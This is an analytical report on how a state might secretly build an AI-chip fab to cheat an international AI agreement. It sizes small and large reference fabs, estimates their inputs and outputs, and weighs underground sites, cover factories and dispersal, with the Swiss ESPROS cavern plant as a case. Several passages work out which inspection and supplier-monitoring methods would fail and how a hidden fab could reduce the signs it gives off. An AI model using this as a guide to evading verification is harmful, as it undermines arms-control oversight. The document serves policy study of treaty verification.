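# How a state might hide a chip fab: underground sites, cover factories and dispersal

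## What a fab is and why a state might hide one

A fab, short for semiconductor fabrication plant, is a factory that builds electronic circuits on thin discs of silicon. Fabs make the chips in phones, cars and washing machines. A few also make the processors that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and training one of the largest AI models can take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Because so few factories make these processors, several groups of researchers have proposed that governments wanting to limit AI begin by counting AI chips as they leave the fab.

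A state could cheat on such an agreement by showing inspectors its known fabs while secretly making more chips under a mountain, inside a factory that officially makes something else, or in stages at several sites. Its chances of success would depend a good deal on what a fab needs to operate.

### From wafer to working chip

A wafer is a polished disc of crystalline silicon, 300 mm across in modern plants and less than a millimetre thick. The fab builds many copies of one circuit, called dies, side by side on it. Large AI processors are close to the biggest die a fab can print in one piece, so only about sixty fit on a wafer.

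A fab builds the circuit in layers, and the wafer goes through much the same cycle for each one. One machine deposits a film of insulator, metal or silicon, sometimes only a few atoms thick. Another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. A scanner then projects the pattern from a plate called a mask onto the resist, one patch at a time. A developer washes away part of the resist, leaving the pattern. A plasma etches away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Finally, the fab strips the leftover resist and cleans the wafer for the next round. Some rounds include extra steps, such as firing ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, heating it, or polishing the surface flat for the next layer.

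The early rounds, called the front end of line, build the transistors. The later rounds, called the back end of line, wire them together with metal.

The two main kinds of scanner are DUV, which uses deep ultraviolet light, and EUV, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. EUV light has a much shorter wavelength and prints finer patterns in fewer passes. A fab without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting one layer over several exposures, with more depositing and etching in between, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has produced 7 nm class chips this way. "7 nm" names a node, or generation of chipmaking process, and no longer measures any one part of the chip. In this report, "mature" means nodes of 28 nm and older, and "advanced" means the 7 nm class and newer.

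Making a 7 nm-class chip takes roughly a thousand steps and about three months, and most of the difficulty lies in getting so many steps right. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time for any given die, only about 37% of dies would work. This share is called the yield, and it depends heavily on defect density, the average number of chip-killing flaws per square centimetre of wafer. Yield is lowest for large dies, because each one is more likely to contain a flaw.

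After the last layer is finished, fine probes test each die, a saw cuts the wafer apart, and the good dies go on to packaging. Packaging gives an ordinary chip a protective case and electrical contacts. An AI chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two into one unit. Different fabs make HBM by a different process. A state with a secret processor fab would therefore still need a source of HBM and advanced packaging to make AI chips.

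### The building and its four needs

A large fab is built in layers, and most of the building exists to serve the cleanroom, the hall where the wafers are processed. A fan deck above the cleanroom pushes air down through filters in the ceiling. Rails under the ceiling carry the wafers from machine to machine in sealed boxes. The air flows out through a perforated floor and a thick concrete slab full of holes, then returns to the fans through shafts. The floor under the slab, called the subfab, holds vacuum pumps, gas treatment equipment and power supplies, with pipes running up to the machines. A water plant, gas tanks, chemical stores, waste treatment and an electrical substation surround these layers.

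The first requirement is a still floor, because a scanner has to place each layer on the one below to within a few nanometres. Engineers grade floors by vibration criterion (VC) curves. The loosest, VC-A, allows a vibration velocity of 50 micrometres per second, and each further letter halves the allowance, down to less than one at VC-G. Scanners usually stand on floors graded about VC-D or VC-E, which allow roughly six and three micrometres per second respectively. The fab's own pumps can push vibration above that limit if they are badly mounted.

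A fab needs very clean air and water. A cleanroom of ISO class 5, a common grade, allows at most 3,520 particles half a micrometre or larger in each cubic metre of air, while ordinary indoor air holds millions. The water that rinses the wafers has almost nothing dissolved in it, and making one finished wafer takes thousands of litres.

A fab needs a large, steady power supply. The biggest fabs draw 100 MW or more, day and night, and a dip lasting a fraction of a second can stop machines and ruin the wafers inside them.

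A fab also needs deliveries of blank wafers, special gases, acids, photoresist, masks and spare parts, and many of its machines need regular visits from the manufacturer's engineers. A state could stockpile some of these supplies for years, but photoresist expires within months.

### What the proposed agreements would watch

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes as far as drafting treaty articles. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of AI training runs. Any cluster of chips above 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) would have to be in a declared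 and monitored facility.

Under Article VI of the draft, monitors would follow every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until its installation in a declared facility. They would cover makers of HBM as well as processors. AI chip production would stop at any plant whose output they could not track. The treaty's executive council could also cap total yearly production to keep any member from building up enough capacity for a sudden exit. Another stated aim is to prevent anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. The article leaves the definition of a chip production facility, and the monitoring methods, to an annex that does not yet exist.

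The draft restricts chipmaking equipment more strictly than chips. Members could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval, but transferring chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus. The reason, according to Scher and colleagues, is that AI chips stay in use for a few years, whereas a fab can go on producing them for many. This also gives a state a motive to hide a fab rather than a stockpile of chips, because a hidden fab can keep replacing ageing chips and adding new ones for as long as it stays secret.

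*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes an international register of the components that matter most for advanced chipmaking, and a system for tracing critical tools and parts as they move between companies. A second registry would record what chipmakers produce and sell. The hope is that missing equipment would reveal a covert fab before anyone found the building. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) had already made verification at fabs conditional on other countries being able to detect each new fab, for instance by following sales of lithography equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes direct surveillance of industrial development for signs of new fab construction.

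However, proposals for AI agreements cover chip production unevenly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds some tracking of chip production in six, inspections of fabs in three and export controls on fab equipment in two.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards because they doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centres. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 AI chips, if it had the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that once production is under control, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts, because no new ones can slip out afterwards. An undeclared fab would undo that control by producing chips that were not in the register.

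### Three ways to make chips in secret

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors might adapt the methods of nuclear treaties to AI chips. It gives the most useful breakdown of how a state might cheat, separating three routes to secret production.

The simplest method is for the state to declare the fab and all its machines but under-report how many chips it makes. To counter this, Baker suggests measuring output with instruments on the machines or their power supplies, checking the fab's purchases of materials, and permanently monitoring the exits.

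A state could also put undeclared machines inside a declared fab. Inspectors would then have to search for equipment as well as count chips, and compare the building with its declared design to find any rooms missing from the drawings. They would also watch what came in through the gates, since a lithography scanner is hard to smuggle in. The line between declared and undeclared production is harder to police when buildings are connected. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, describes two Chinese fab buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers, so they operate as one cleanroom. One building works on advanced logic for AI chips and is under US sanctions. The other is allowed to import equipment because it officially runs only older processes. SemiAnalysis suspects that the two share more than the bridge, but it offers no proof.

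Baker's remaining route is the undeclared fab, which he introduces with the word "theoretically". Most of the tools above don't work here, because nobody can put a meter on a machine or a camera at a gate without knowing where it is. That leaves satellites and other national intelligence, monitoring of suppliers' sales, and challenge inspections. In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a suspect site, so its value depends on how well founded the suspicion is.

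The nuclear record gives some reason to worry about this gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency's older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and, Baker reports, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret sites mainly from intelligence services' tips, and Iran admitted to the enrichment plant at Fordow only shortly before Western states announced it. Every weapons programme that slipped past the safeguards still came to light or ended before it had produced a bomb, though routine inspections seldom found the hidden plants.

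### Published views on whether a secret fab could work

Most people who have written on the question think a secret fab is unrealistic for now, mainly because of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, that two or three firms dominate HBM, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, builds all EUV scanners. They call this chain "hard to clandestinely replicate". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar point by comparing chipmaking with nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in chipmaking depend on one company. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks a new method of making AI chips without huge fabs is unlikely in the near term, because new chipmaking processes have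 historically taken decades to mature.

Scher and Thiergart write that "covertly building a chip supply chain appears very difficult", and add that regulation with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect an attempt. They say this in a note to one entry in a long table of verification methods, and describe the table's feasibility ratings as preliminary and quick. Their main text gives a little more reasoning. Because the chain is narrow, governments could track critical components such as EUV machines and probably prevent covert production for years.

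There are two problems with relying on that judgement. Tracking EUV machines would not detect a fab that uses only DUV scanners, which are already in mature-node fabs in many countries. The judgement also concerns a whole supply chain, which a cheating state may not need to build in secret because it could divert machines and chemicals from an industry it runs openly. This matters most for China, whose emerging domestic supply chain Scher and colleagues mention as a caveat. SemiAnalysis describes a network of fabs around the Chinese company Huawei that is intended to provide domestic capacity at every step, from advanced logic to memory and packaging.

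Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such fabs would be too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to hold for some years. But better algorithms let developers reach the same AI capability with less computing, and Barnett cites estimates of the yearly saving that range from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at threefold, three years of progress would cut the computing needed to one twenty-seventh. Koopmanschap and Barten say a covert fab becomes feasible as this requirement drops. They do not think a fab would be the first facility a state could hide, since it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data centre its chips would fill.

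The paper covers all this in a few sentences. It works through power draw, cooling equipment and floor area for data centres of several sizes, but gives no figures for fabs. One step in its argument also looks doubtful. A state that needs less computing needs fewer wafers and so a smaller fab, but not obviously a simpler process. A 7 nm-class line needs nearly the same kinds of machines, gases and skills for a hundred wafers a month as for ten thousand. The process gets simpler only if the state settles for an older node and slower chips.

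These opinions are less independent than their number suggests. Scher, Thiergart and Barnett all wrote from MIRI, and Koopmanschap and Barten took their framework from the MIRI draft. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled covert AI projects as part of Plan A, its scenario in which two governments bring nearly all AI chips under joint control. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group reports that its members had different intuitions on the subject and still have "substantial uncertainty". The common view that secret fabs are impractical may well be right, but it rests mostly on how concentrated the industry is, and hardly at all on an engineer's account of what would go wrong in a particular tunnel or disguised factory.

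### Underground, under cover, or in pieces

A state could hide an undeclared fab underground. Rock conceals the building from satellites and, at a site with little ground vibration, may provide a stable floor. But every level of the fab, from fan deck to subfab, has to fit into a cavern, and all the air, water, power and waste must pass through tunnels.

Alternatively, a state could secretly make chips in a cover facility, a visible building with a genuine or pretended other use. The best candidates already have cleanrooms and receive the right chemicals, such as a declared mature-node fab, a display factory or a university laboratory. If the building is a declared fab, this is Baker's case of undeclared machines in a declared fab. Otherwise, it is a complete undeclared fab inside another kind of facility.

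Dispersal means dividing the work among several sites, each small enough to look harmless. The chipmaking cycle is hard to divide because a wafer returns to the scanner dozens of times, and some steps have a queue-time limit, the longest a wafer can wait before its surface spoils, which is sometimes only hours. The work splits more naturally between the front end and the back end of line, and again before packaging.

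## How large a useful secret fab would have to be

A fab is worth hiding only if it makes enough chips to matter. A reasonable target is 100,000 H100-equivalents a year, about as many as the largest AI training runs use. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively tried might be able to hide a data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, so a year's output would fill one at the top of that range. That output would still be only about 0.5% of the global stock. This figure is based on the research group Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 3% of the stock, into China by the end of 2025.

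### From wafers to working dies

Large AI processors have dies of about 800 mm². A standard approximation for how many whole dies fit on a round wafer is

N = πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, which comes to 88 for a 300 mm wafer. The second term removes the dies that the round edge would cut off, about 24 in this case. That leaves 64. A real wafer holds slightly fewer, because the saw needs gaps between dies and the outermost few millimetres are unusable.

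Not all of the 64 will work. If flaws land at random, independently of each other, and a single flaw kills a die, then the yield is

Y = exp(−A·D)

where D is the defect density. This is the Poisson formula for the chance of getting zero flaws when the average is A·D. With 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, a die of 8 cm² has 0.8 flaws on average, and 45% of dies have none. About 29 dies per wafer work, so a fab with 1,000 wafer starts per month makes roughly 350,000 working dies a year.

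The exponential makes this result very sensitive to defect density. If three dies equal one H100, the target requires 300,000 working dies a year, and the size of the fab depends on D as follows:

| Flaws per cm² | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafer starts per month for 300,000 dies a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 43 | 580 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 29 | 870 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 13 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.2 | 21,000 |

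A density of 0.1 is a good result. TSMC reached about that level at 7 nm while producing chips in very large volumes, which give engineers many chances to find and fix the causes of flaws. A new fab would start with a higher density, and concealment would probably slow its improvement.

However, the Poisson formula underestimates the share of usable dies. An AI processor consists mostly of copies of the same core, so its maker can switch off faulty cores and still sell the chip. The die of Nvidia's A100 has 128 main cores, and the finished product uses 108. Huawei's Ascend 910C, a Chinese AI chip with two processor dies in one package, may be another example. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 24 main cores per die and *Ascend to Science* (2026) lists 25, which would make sense if Huawei sells more than one grade. Flaws also tend to cluster, which leaves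 more dies without any flaws than the formula predicts.

A state with a poor process could also make smaller dies. About 143 dies of 400 mm² fit on a wafer, and at 0.1 flaws per square centimetre 96 of them work. That is as much working silicon as 48 large dies, compared with 29 before. But the state would have to join more dies together, and the links between dies are slower than wires on a single die.

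Figures for China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, suggest that 29 good dies per wafer is optimistic but not absurd. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecasts that SMIC would have 60,000 advanced wafer starts per month in 2026, and that a single-digit percentage of this capacity could produce more than a million Ascend dies a year. That works out to about 28 good dies per wafer if the share is 5%, and about 15 if it is 9%. The report describes SMIC's yields on large dies as poor, so 15 is probably the safer guide. At that rate, the fab with 1,000 wafer starts per month would produce about 180,000 dies a year.

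### What a 7 nm die is worth

One third of an H100 is a reasonable estimate for the performance of a 7 nm-class die. *Ascend to Science* lists a peak of 379 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each 910C die, and *SGEMM-cube* (2025) gives 989 trillion for the H100, a ratio of 0.38. The A100, which TSMC makes at 7 nm, reaches 312 trillion, or 0.32 of the H100's peak.

Peak speeds overstate the performance of chips whose software or memory cannot keep up. The Council on Foreign Relations cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. The 910C has two dies, so each provides 30% of an H100's performance.

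For work limited mainly by memory speed, which often includes running a finished model for users, a 910C die is equivalent to nearly half an H100. Each die can read 1.6 terabytes per second from its memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. For training, a third is the better estimate, so 350,000 dies equal about 115,000 H100s.

### Two reference fabs

We can judge each hiding place by whether two hypothetical fabs would fit in it. Both run a 7 nm-class process using only DUV scanners. The small reference fab starts 1,000 wafers per month and just meets the target. The large one starts 10,000 and would make more than a million H100-equivalents a year. The small fab's capacity is less than 2% of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026, and the large fab's is about 17%.

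| | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Working dies per year | 350,000 | 3.5 million |
| H100-equivalents per year | 115,000 | 1.15 million |
| Process and measuring tools | 150 | 400 |
| Scanners (included above) | 4 | 10 |
| Cleanroom | 4,000 m² | 15,000 m² |
| Total floor area | 15,000 m² | 50,000 m² |
| Average power | 10 MW | 50 MW |
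| Water per day, before recycling | 1,000 m³ | 6,000 m³ |
| Staff | 400 | 1,200 |

The output figures assume 0.1 defects per square centimetre. The physical figures are estimates scaled down from much larger fabs, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two. Those for the small fab are the least certain, because hardly anyone builds a commercial fab of that size.

Making a 7 nm chip without EUV takes roughly 80 exposures. About half are done on immersion scanners, DUV machines that hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. An immersion scanner can manage perhaps 100,000 exposures a month in practice. The large fab needs 400,000 a month, so it would need four or five of these machines, a spare, and a similar number of simpler scanners for the coarse layers. The small fab needs only 40,000, less than half of one machine's capacity, but it would still need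 a second immersion scanner to keep running if the first broke down. Patel and colleagues consider ASML's NXT:1980, a common immersion model, fully capable of 7 nm-class logic. In 2025 ASML could still sell it to some Chinese fabs.

Intel says a typical large fab has about 1,200 tools in total. Rapidus, a Japanese company trying to make 2 nm chips, had connected more than 200 tools at its pilot line by mid-2025, before making anything in volume. A 7 nm line without EUV is somewhat simpler, so 150 tools is a plausible minimum.

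Two ways of estimating the large reference fab's cleanroom give different areas. TSMC announced 160,000 m² of cleanroom for a million wafers a year when it broke ground on its Fab 18 in 2018, which scales down to about 19,000 m². Allowing 25 m² for each tool and the space around it gives only 10,000 m², so the table uses a figure in between. For the small fab, the number of tools sets the limit, and 150 tools take up nearly 4,000 m².

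The floor area outside the cleanroom is for the subfab and utilities. Terafab AI's *Description of Eligible Property*, a tax filing for a giant chip plant in Texas, also lists chillers and warehouses. Fab 18's total floor area is about six times its cleanroom area. A state willing to do without comfortable offices might manage with three or four times.

TSMC's first fab in Arizona, planned for 20,000 wafer starts per month, gives a basis for estimating power, water and staff. It uses about 2.85 GWh of electricity a day, an average of 119 MW, and about 18,000 m³ of water a day. A fab half the size would need about 60 MW, and the large reference fab would need slightly less because it has no EUV scanners, which draw about a megawatt each. Halving the water use gives 9,000 m³ a day, but cooling towers evaporate a lot of water in Arizona's heat. Industry averages of around 10 m³ per wafer would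 imply nearer 3,000 m³ a day. TSMC originally planned 1,600 jobs for the Arizona fab and has since hired considerably more.

### Why a small fab is not a tenth of a large one

The small reference fab makes a tenth as many chips as the large one, but it needs more than a third as many tools, over a quarter as much cleanroom space and a third as many staff. This is mainly because a process needs at least one of every type of tool, however few wafers pass through. Ion implanters, furnaces, polishers, metal deposition chambers and inspection microscopes all do different jobs, and some steps can't share a chamber because traces of one material would ruin the next step. In a small fab, most of these machines are idle much of the time.

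Idle machines still use power and take up space. Vacuum pumps keep running, and the fans have to clean the whole room's air whether it holds ten wafers or ten thousand. A small fab also can't cut its staff in proportion to its output, because each group of tools needs someone who understands it, and running day and night takes four or five crews.

The building therefore barely shrinks below about 1,000 wafer starts per month. A fab with 100 wafer starts per month would need nearly the same 150 tools and perhaps 3,500 m² of cleanroom, but would make only about 11,000 H100-equivalents a year. A cheating state gains little by going that small, unless it leaves out some of the tools and sends wafers elsewhere for those steps.

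Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre its chips would fill. They are clearly right for a data centre of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which needs only about 1 MW, because a fab cannot shrink to match. In their figures, a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in roughly 2,000 m². One of 100,000 would then draw about 100 MW, ten times as much as the small reference fab, and have a floor area similar to the fab's. It would draw even more power with 7 nm chips, which do less computation per watt than an H100.

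### What comes in and goes out each week

The small fab starts about 230 wafers a week, and the large one 2,300. A bare 300 mm wafer weighs about 130 grams. The other quantities are rough estimates based on typical use per wafer, and are probably accurate only to within a factor of two or three.

| Per week | Small reference fab | Large reference fab |
|---|---|---|
| **In:** blank wafers | 30 kg | 300 kg |
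| Acids, solvents and other liquids | 10–20 tonnes | 100–200 tonnes |
| Nitrogen | 100 tonnes | 1,000 tonnes |
| Photoresist | tens of litres | hundreds of litres |
| Special gases | dozens of cylinders | hundreds of cylinders |
| Spare parts | a few pallets | several truckloads |
| **Out:** working dies | 10 kg | 100 kg |
| Spent chemicals and sludge | 10–20 tonnes | 100–200 tonnes |
| Waste water, before recycling | up to 7,000 m³ | up to 40,000 m³ |

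The product is the easiest item to hide. The small fab makes about 6,600 dies a week, which would fit in a suitcase. The blank wafers it needs are almost as easy to hide, because they fill only about ten shipping boxes a week and make up far less than a thousandth of world sales.

Nitrogen is the heaviest supply. A fab uses it to flush machines and keep air off the wafers. Five tankers of nitrogen a week would be noticeable at a site with no apparent need for it, so a hidden fab would probably separate its own from the air, as many large fabs already do. That requires only electricity and a fairly tall piece of equipment. The fab could also recycle much of its water. Treating acids on site would replace tankers of liquid waste with truckloads of salts and sludge.

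The small fab would need one or two tanker loads of chemicals a week, which is modest for any chemical user. The large fab would need one or two a day, and hauling away the waste would take about as many trips.

Given these quantities, monitoring suppliers' sales, as Baker suggests, would work badly for sulphuric acid or blank wafers, because a state with declared fabs could over-order them by a few percent. It would work better for items that few companies make and only advanced fabs buy. These include photoresist for immersion scanners, because the fab needs fresh supplies every few months, and replacement lasers and lens parts, because the manufacturer usually knows which scanner each one is for.

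### Memory and packaging

A 910C has eight stacks of HBM for its two processor dies, so each die needs four. The small reference fab would use about 1.4 million stacks a year and the large one about 14 million.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. That is slightly more than the small fab would need and a seventh of what the large one would. They thought the shortage would ease because CXMT had ample wafer capacity and mainly lacked the equipment to convert it to HBM.

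A stockpile of foreign HBM would be enough for the small fab. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of US export controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. Those stacks would supply the small reference fab for five years and the large one for six months. China's total purchases of foreign HBM, 13 million stacks, would supply the large fab for slightly less than a year.

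If a state also had to make the memory in secret, its memory fab would have to be bigger than its processor fab. One DRAM wafer yields about 40 stacks, assuming eight memory dies per stack and ordinary losses. The small reference fab would therefore need about 3,000 memory wafers a month, three times its own output, and the large one would need 30,000.

Packaging is a smaller problem. The small fab's dies would make 175,000 two-die packages a year, or about 480 a day. A common design mounts the dies and memory on a silicon interposer, a large slice of silicon with wiring but no transistors. Only about fifteen interposers fit on a wafer, so the small fab would need roughly 1,000 interposer wafers a month, which a mature-node fab can make. The assembly line could be in a separate building with a less demanding cleanroom, but it would still need machines that place and bond dies to within a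 few micrometres. The large fab's dies would make nearly 5,000 packages a day, the output of a substantial commercial plant.

### Terafab and the size of a secret fab

The public pictures chip plants as much larger than either reference fab. The extreme case is Terafab, which Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla are building in Grimes County, Texas. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) describes a facility of 100 million square feet (9.3 million m²) and a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion, with 3,000 jobs. The largest existing building, in Chengdu, has less than a fifth of that floor space (Hong, 2026, *Everything’s bigger in Texas*).

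The small reference fab would need about a six-hundredth of Terafab's planned area, and the large one about a two-hundredth. Musk has mentioned 10 gigawatts of power for Terafab at full scale, according to Built In's *What Is Elon Musk’s Terafab Project?*, which is a thousand times what the small fab would draw. Part of the difference is that Terafab puts logic, memory and packaging on one campus. These are normally at separate plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. Most of the difference, though, comes from Terafab's planned output. It aims to make enough chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, or about a billion H100-equivalents at about a kilowatt each.

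Anyone can follow the project through public records. The Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026) lists individual plots of land and describes up to four phases costing between $55 billion and $119 billion. Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that the company had filed construction permits by early December 2026.

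The best-known drone footage shows a different site, a research fab next to Tesla's car factory near Austin that SpaceX calls a precursor to Terafab. Tesla broke ground there in April 2026, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*. *Drone flyover reveals rapid progress at Elon Musk’s new ATCF chip fab* (Tyson, 2026) covers the flights. By September they had shown a vibration-resistant foundation, which strongly suggests chipmaking, according to *Tesla & SpaceX Chip Fab at Giga Texas* (2026) by the accessory seller Basenor. Even this precursor would have more than three times the floor area of the large reference fab, based on the planned 2 million square feet (about 186,000 m²) reported by The Real Deal (2026).

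Terafab is a poor guide to what inspectors should look for, because a secret fab could be the size of an ordinary factory and still make enough chips to break an agreement.

### Where each fab would fit

If built underground, the small reference fab would need a cavern roughly 25 m wide and 160 m long for the cleanroom, tall enough to fit the fan deck above it and the subfab below, plus more chambers for the utilities. Engineers have dug caverns of that width for hydroelectric plants. The large fab would need about four such caverns, as much space again for its utilities, and a way to remove about 50 MW of heat.

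Commercial 300 mm fabs often have tens of thousands of square metres of cleanroom, so a declared mature-node fab could hold the small fab in a corner. The large fab would need most of a building at such a site. Either would fit in a display factory, where cleanrooms can exceed 100,000 m², although the floors and air might not be good enough for advanced chips.

University cleanrooms are too small for either fab. Most have between a few hundred and 2,000 m², and none has a plausible need for 10 MW of power. Imec, a big research institute in Belgium, has about 12,000 m² of cleanroom, including a 300 mm line. An institute of that size could physically hold the small fab but not the large one.

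Splitting the small fab over several sites would make each building smaller, but the total would rise above 150 tools if sites needed their own scanners, cleaning tools and measuring equipment. The large fab already has several of most machines, so splitting it would require fewer extra ones. If it were split evenly over five sites, each would still need at least 3,000 m² of cleanroom and a 10 MW power supply, nearly as much as the entire small fab.

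## Whether a fab can work underground

### A chip plant in a Swiss mountain

ESPROS Photonics has openly built a chip plant in solid rock. The company makes light sensors for 3D cameras in Sargans, a small town in eastern Switzerland. Its cavern is in the Gonzen, a mountain where miners dug 90 km of tunnels in search of iron ore. Amberg Engineering, which designed the cavern, says it is 18 m high, 18 m wide and 100 m long, with a smaller one nearby.

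Beat De Coi, the founder of ESPROS Photonics, wanted his own plant because he could not buy suitable chips for the door and lift sensors his earlier company made. ESPROS announced a 120 million franc facility in *Sargans gets new microchip plant* (2007). *Heureka!* (2023), a magazine from the Swiss engineering industry association Swissmem, reports a planned cost of about 160 million francs. ESPROS spent around 100 million, including its research and development.

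*Made in Switzerland...inside a mountain* (Hewett, 2011) describes a 2,700 m² class 1 cleanroom. Class 1 is an older grade, about a hundred times stricter than ISO class 5. The main cavern's floor is only 1,800 m², so a cleanroom of that size would need a second level or part of the smaller cavern. ESPROS designed its sensors for a 150 nm process, which was modern around 2000.

ESPROS's head of marketing told Hewett that the company went underground mainly for financial reasons. Solid rock made expensive vibration isolation unnecessary, and the air inside stayed at 14 °C all year, so the climate was cheaper to control. The company also paid only small royalties for the site instead of buying land, and it sold the excavated rock to builders for a seven-digit sum.

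The mountain plant probably never made complete chips. In 2011 an outside foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, still processed the wafers. ESPROS did the testing, packaging and work on the back of the wafer, and hoped to have the whole fab running within two years. In 2017 it instead put its new sensors into mass production with TSMC, according to *Espros, Taiwan Semiconductor Finalize Mass Production Contract* (2017). Image Sensors World's *Espros Ports its CCD on CMOS Process to TSMC Fab* (2017) identifies the plant as SSMC, a TSMC affiliate.

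In 2023, Swissmem's reporter found ESPROS making chips "partly" underground and using the cavern for tests. By then the cleanroom had to meet class 100, roughly ISO class 5. ESPROS Photonics' job advertisement for a *Senior semiconductor technology expert*, still online in 2025, mentions outside foundries and describes the company's own wafer work as backside processing and coating. The company's technical sheet, *epc OHC15L ESPROS Photonic CMOS® Process*, offers customers a complete process on 200 mm wafers, from transistors to six layers of metal, but gives no location for any step.

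None of these accounts describes ESPROS building transistors inside the mountain, and none explains why the plan changed. It probably changed for commercial reasons. De Coi said in 2017 that he wanted a supply chain able to handle the industry's growth, and a firm with a few dozen employees could hardly match TSMC's costs. ESPROS shows that engineers can build a cleanroom in rock and do some wafer work there. It is only weak evidence that they could also carry out underground the hundreds of deposition and etching steps that produce most of a fab's heat and use most of its dangerous gases.

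### Still rock and shaking machines

Engineers check a floor against the VC curves by measuring its vibration in frequency bands a third of an octave wide. The floor passes if the root-mean-square velocity, a kind of average, stays under the limit in every band. Gordon and Ungar (1983), in *Vibration as a Parameter in the Design of Microelectronic Facilities*, already measured floors this way. The usual limit for fabs was then 25 micrometres per second, about a fifth of what a person can feel. That is the same as today's VC-B limit and eight times the VC-E limit.

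The distance a floor moves depends on frequency as well as velocity:

x = v/2πf

where v is the velocity and f the frequency. A VC-D floor vibrating at 10 Hz and 6.25 micrometres per second therefore moves by about 100 nm. That is far more than the few nanometres of error a scanner can allow between layers, so scanners also stand on mounts that cancel most of the remaining motion. The mounts can do this only if the floor is fairly still to begin with.

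Rock helps limit vibration because a given force moves stiff ground less than soft ground. The valley floor at Sargans is loose river sediment, and Swissmem says vibration from trains and lorries spreads through it like rings in a puddle. A cavern in the mountain avoids most of this vibration.

However, a surface fab can solve the same vibration problem one machine at a time. Daeil Systems, which sells isolation platforms, measured the floor under an inspection machine at the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong. The floor failed VC-D, with a vertical velocity of 9.0 micrometres per second. On the company's platform, the velocity was 1.1. A seller's own measurements deserve some caution, but these suggest that good rock saves a fab some isolation equipment and offers little benefit that a surface fab couldn't buy.

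The larger problem is the fab's own machinery. Gordon and Ungar call the fans, pumps and chillers the major source of vibration in a working fab, and put the installed mechanical power at more than 0.1 horsepower per square foot of cleanroom, or about 800 watts per square metre. At that rate, the small reference fab would have over 3 MW of machinery running day and night near its scanners.

A fab's scanners stand on a slab above the subfab, and the slab can vibrate even if the columns supporting it rest on solid rock. Gordon and Ungar analysed 13 working fabs and found that vibration peaked at the floor's natural frequency and that its strength depended closely on the floor's stiffness. A fab in a cavern would therefore need the same thick slab and closely spaced columns as any other.

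The Italian-French company SGS-Thomson (now STMicroelectronics) faced an extreme vibration problem in the 1990s, when it built a fab in Catania, at the foot of the volcano Etna. Vollmer's *Building Vibration-free Environment* reports that the fab stands on 520 concrete pillars driven 32 m into the ground. Flexible joints separate the fab from neighbouring buildings, and separate the pillars under the cleanroom from the surrounding floors and walls. All the motors sit on springs, and water flows slowly through the pipes to keep them from shaking. The target was vibration below 3.15 micrometres per second between 4 and 100 Hz, which is VC-E. Vollmer writes that early results "exceeded" the target, presumably meaning that the floor vibrated less than required.

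Most of these measures would work in a cavern, but separating large utility equipment from the cleanroom is harder underground. Cheshire and Brown (2024) advise this separation in *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*, and surface fabs usually put the equipment in another building. An underground fab would require digging a second cavern and leaving enough rock between the two.

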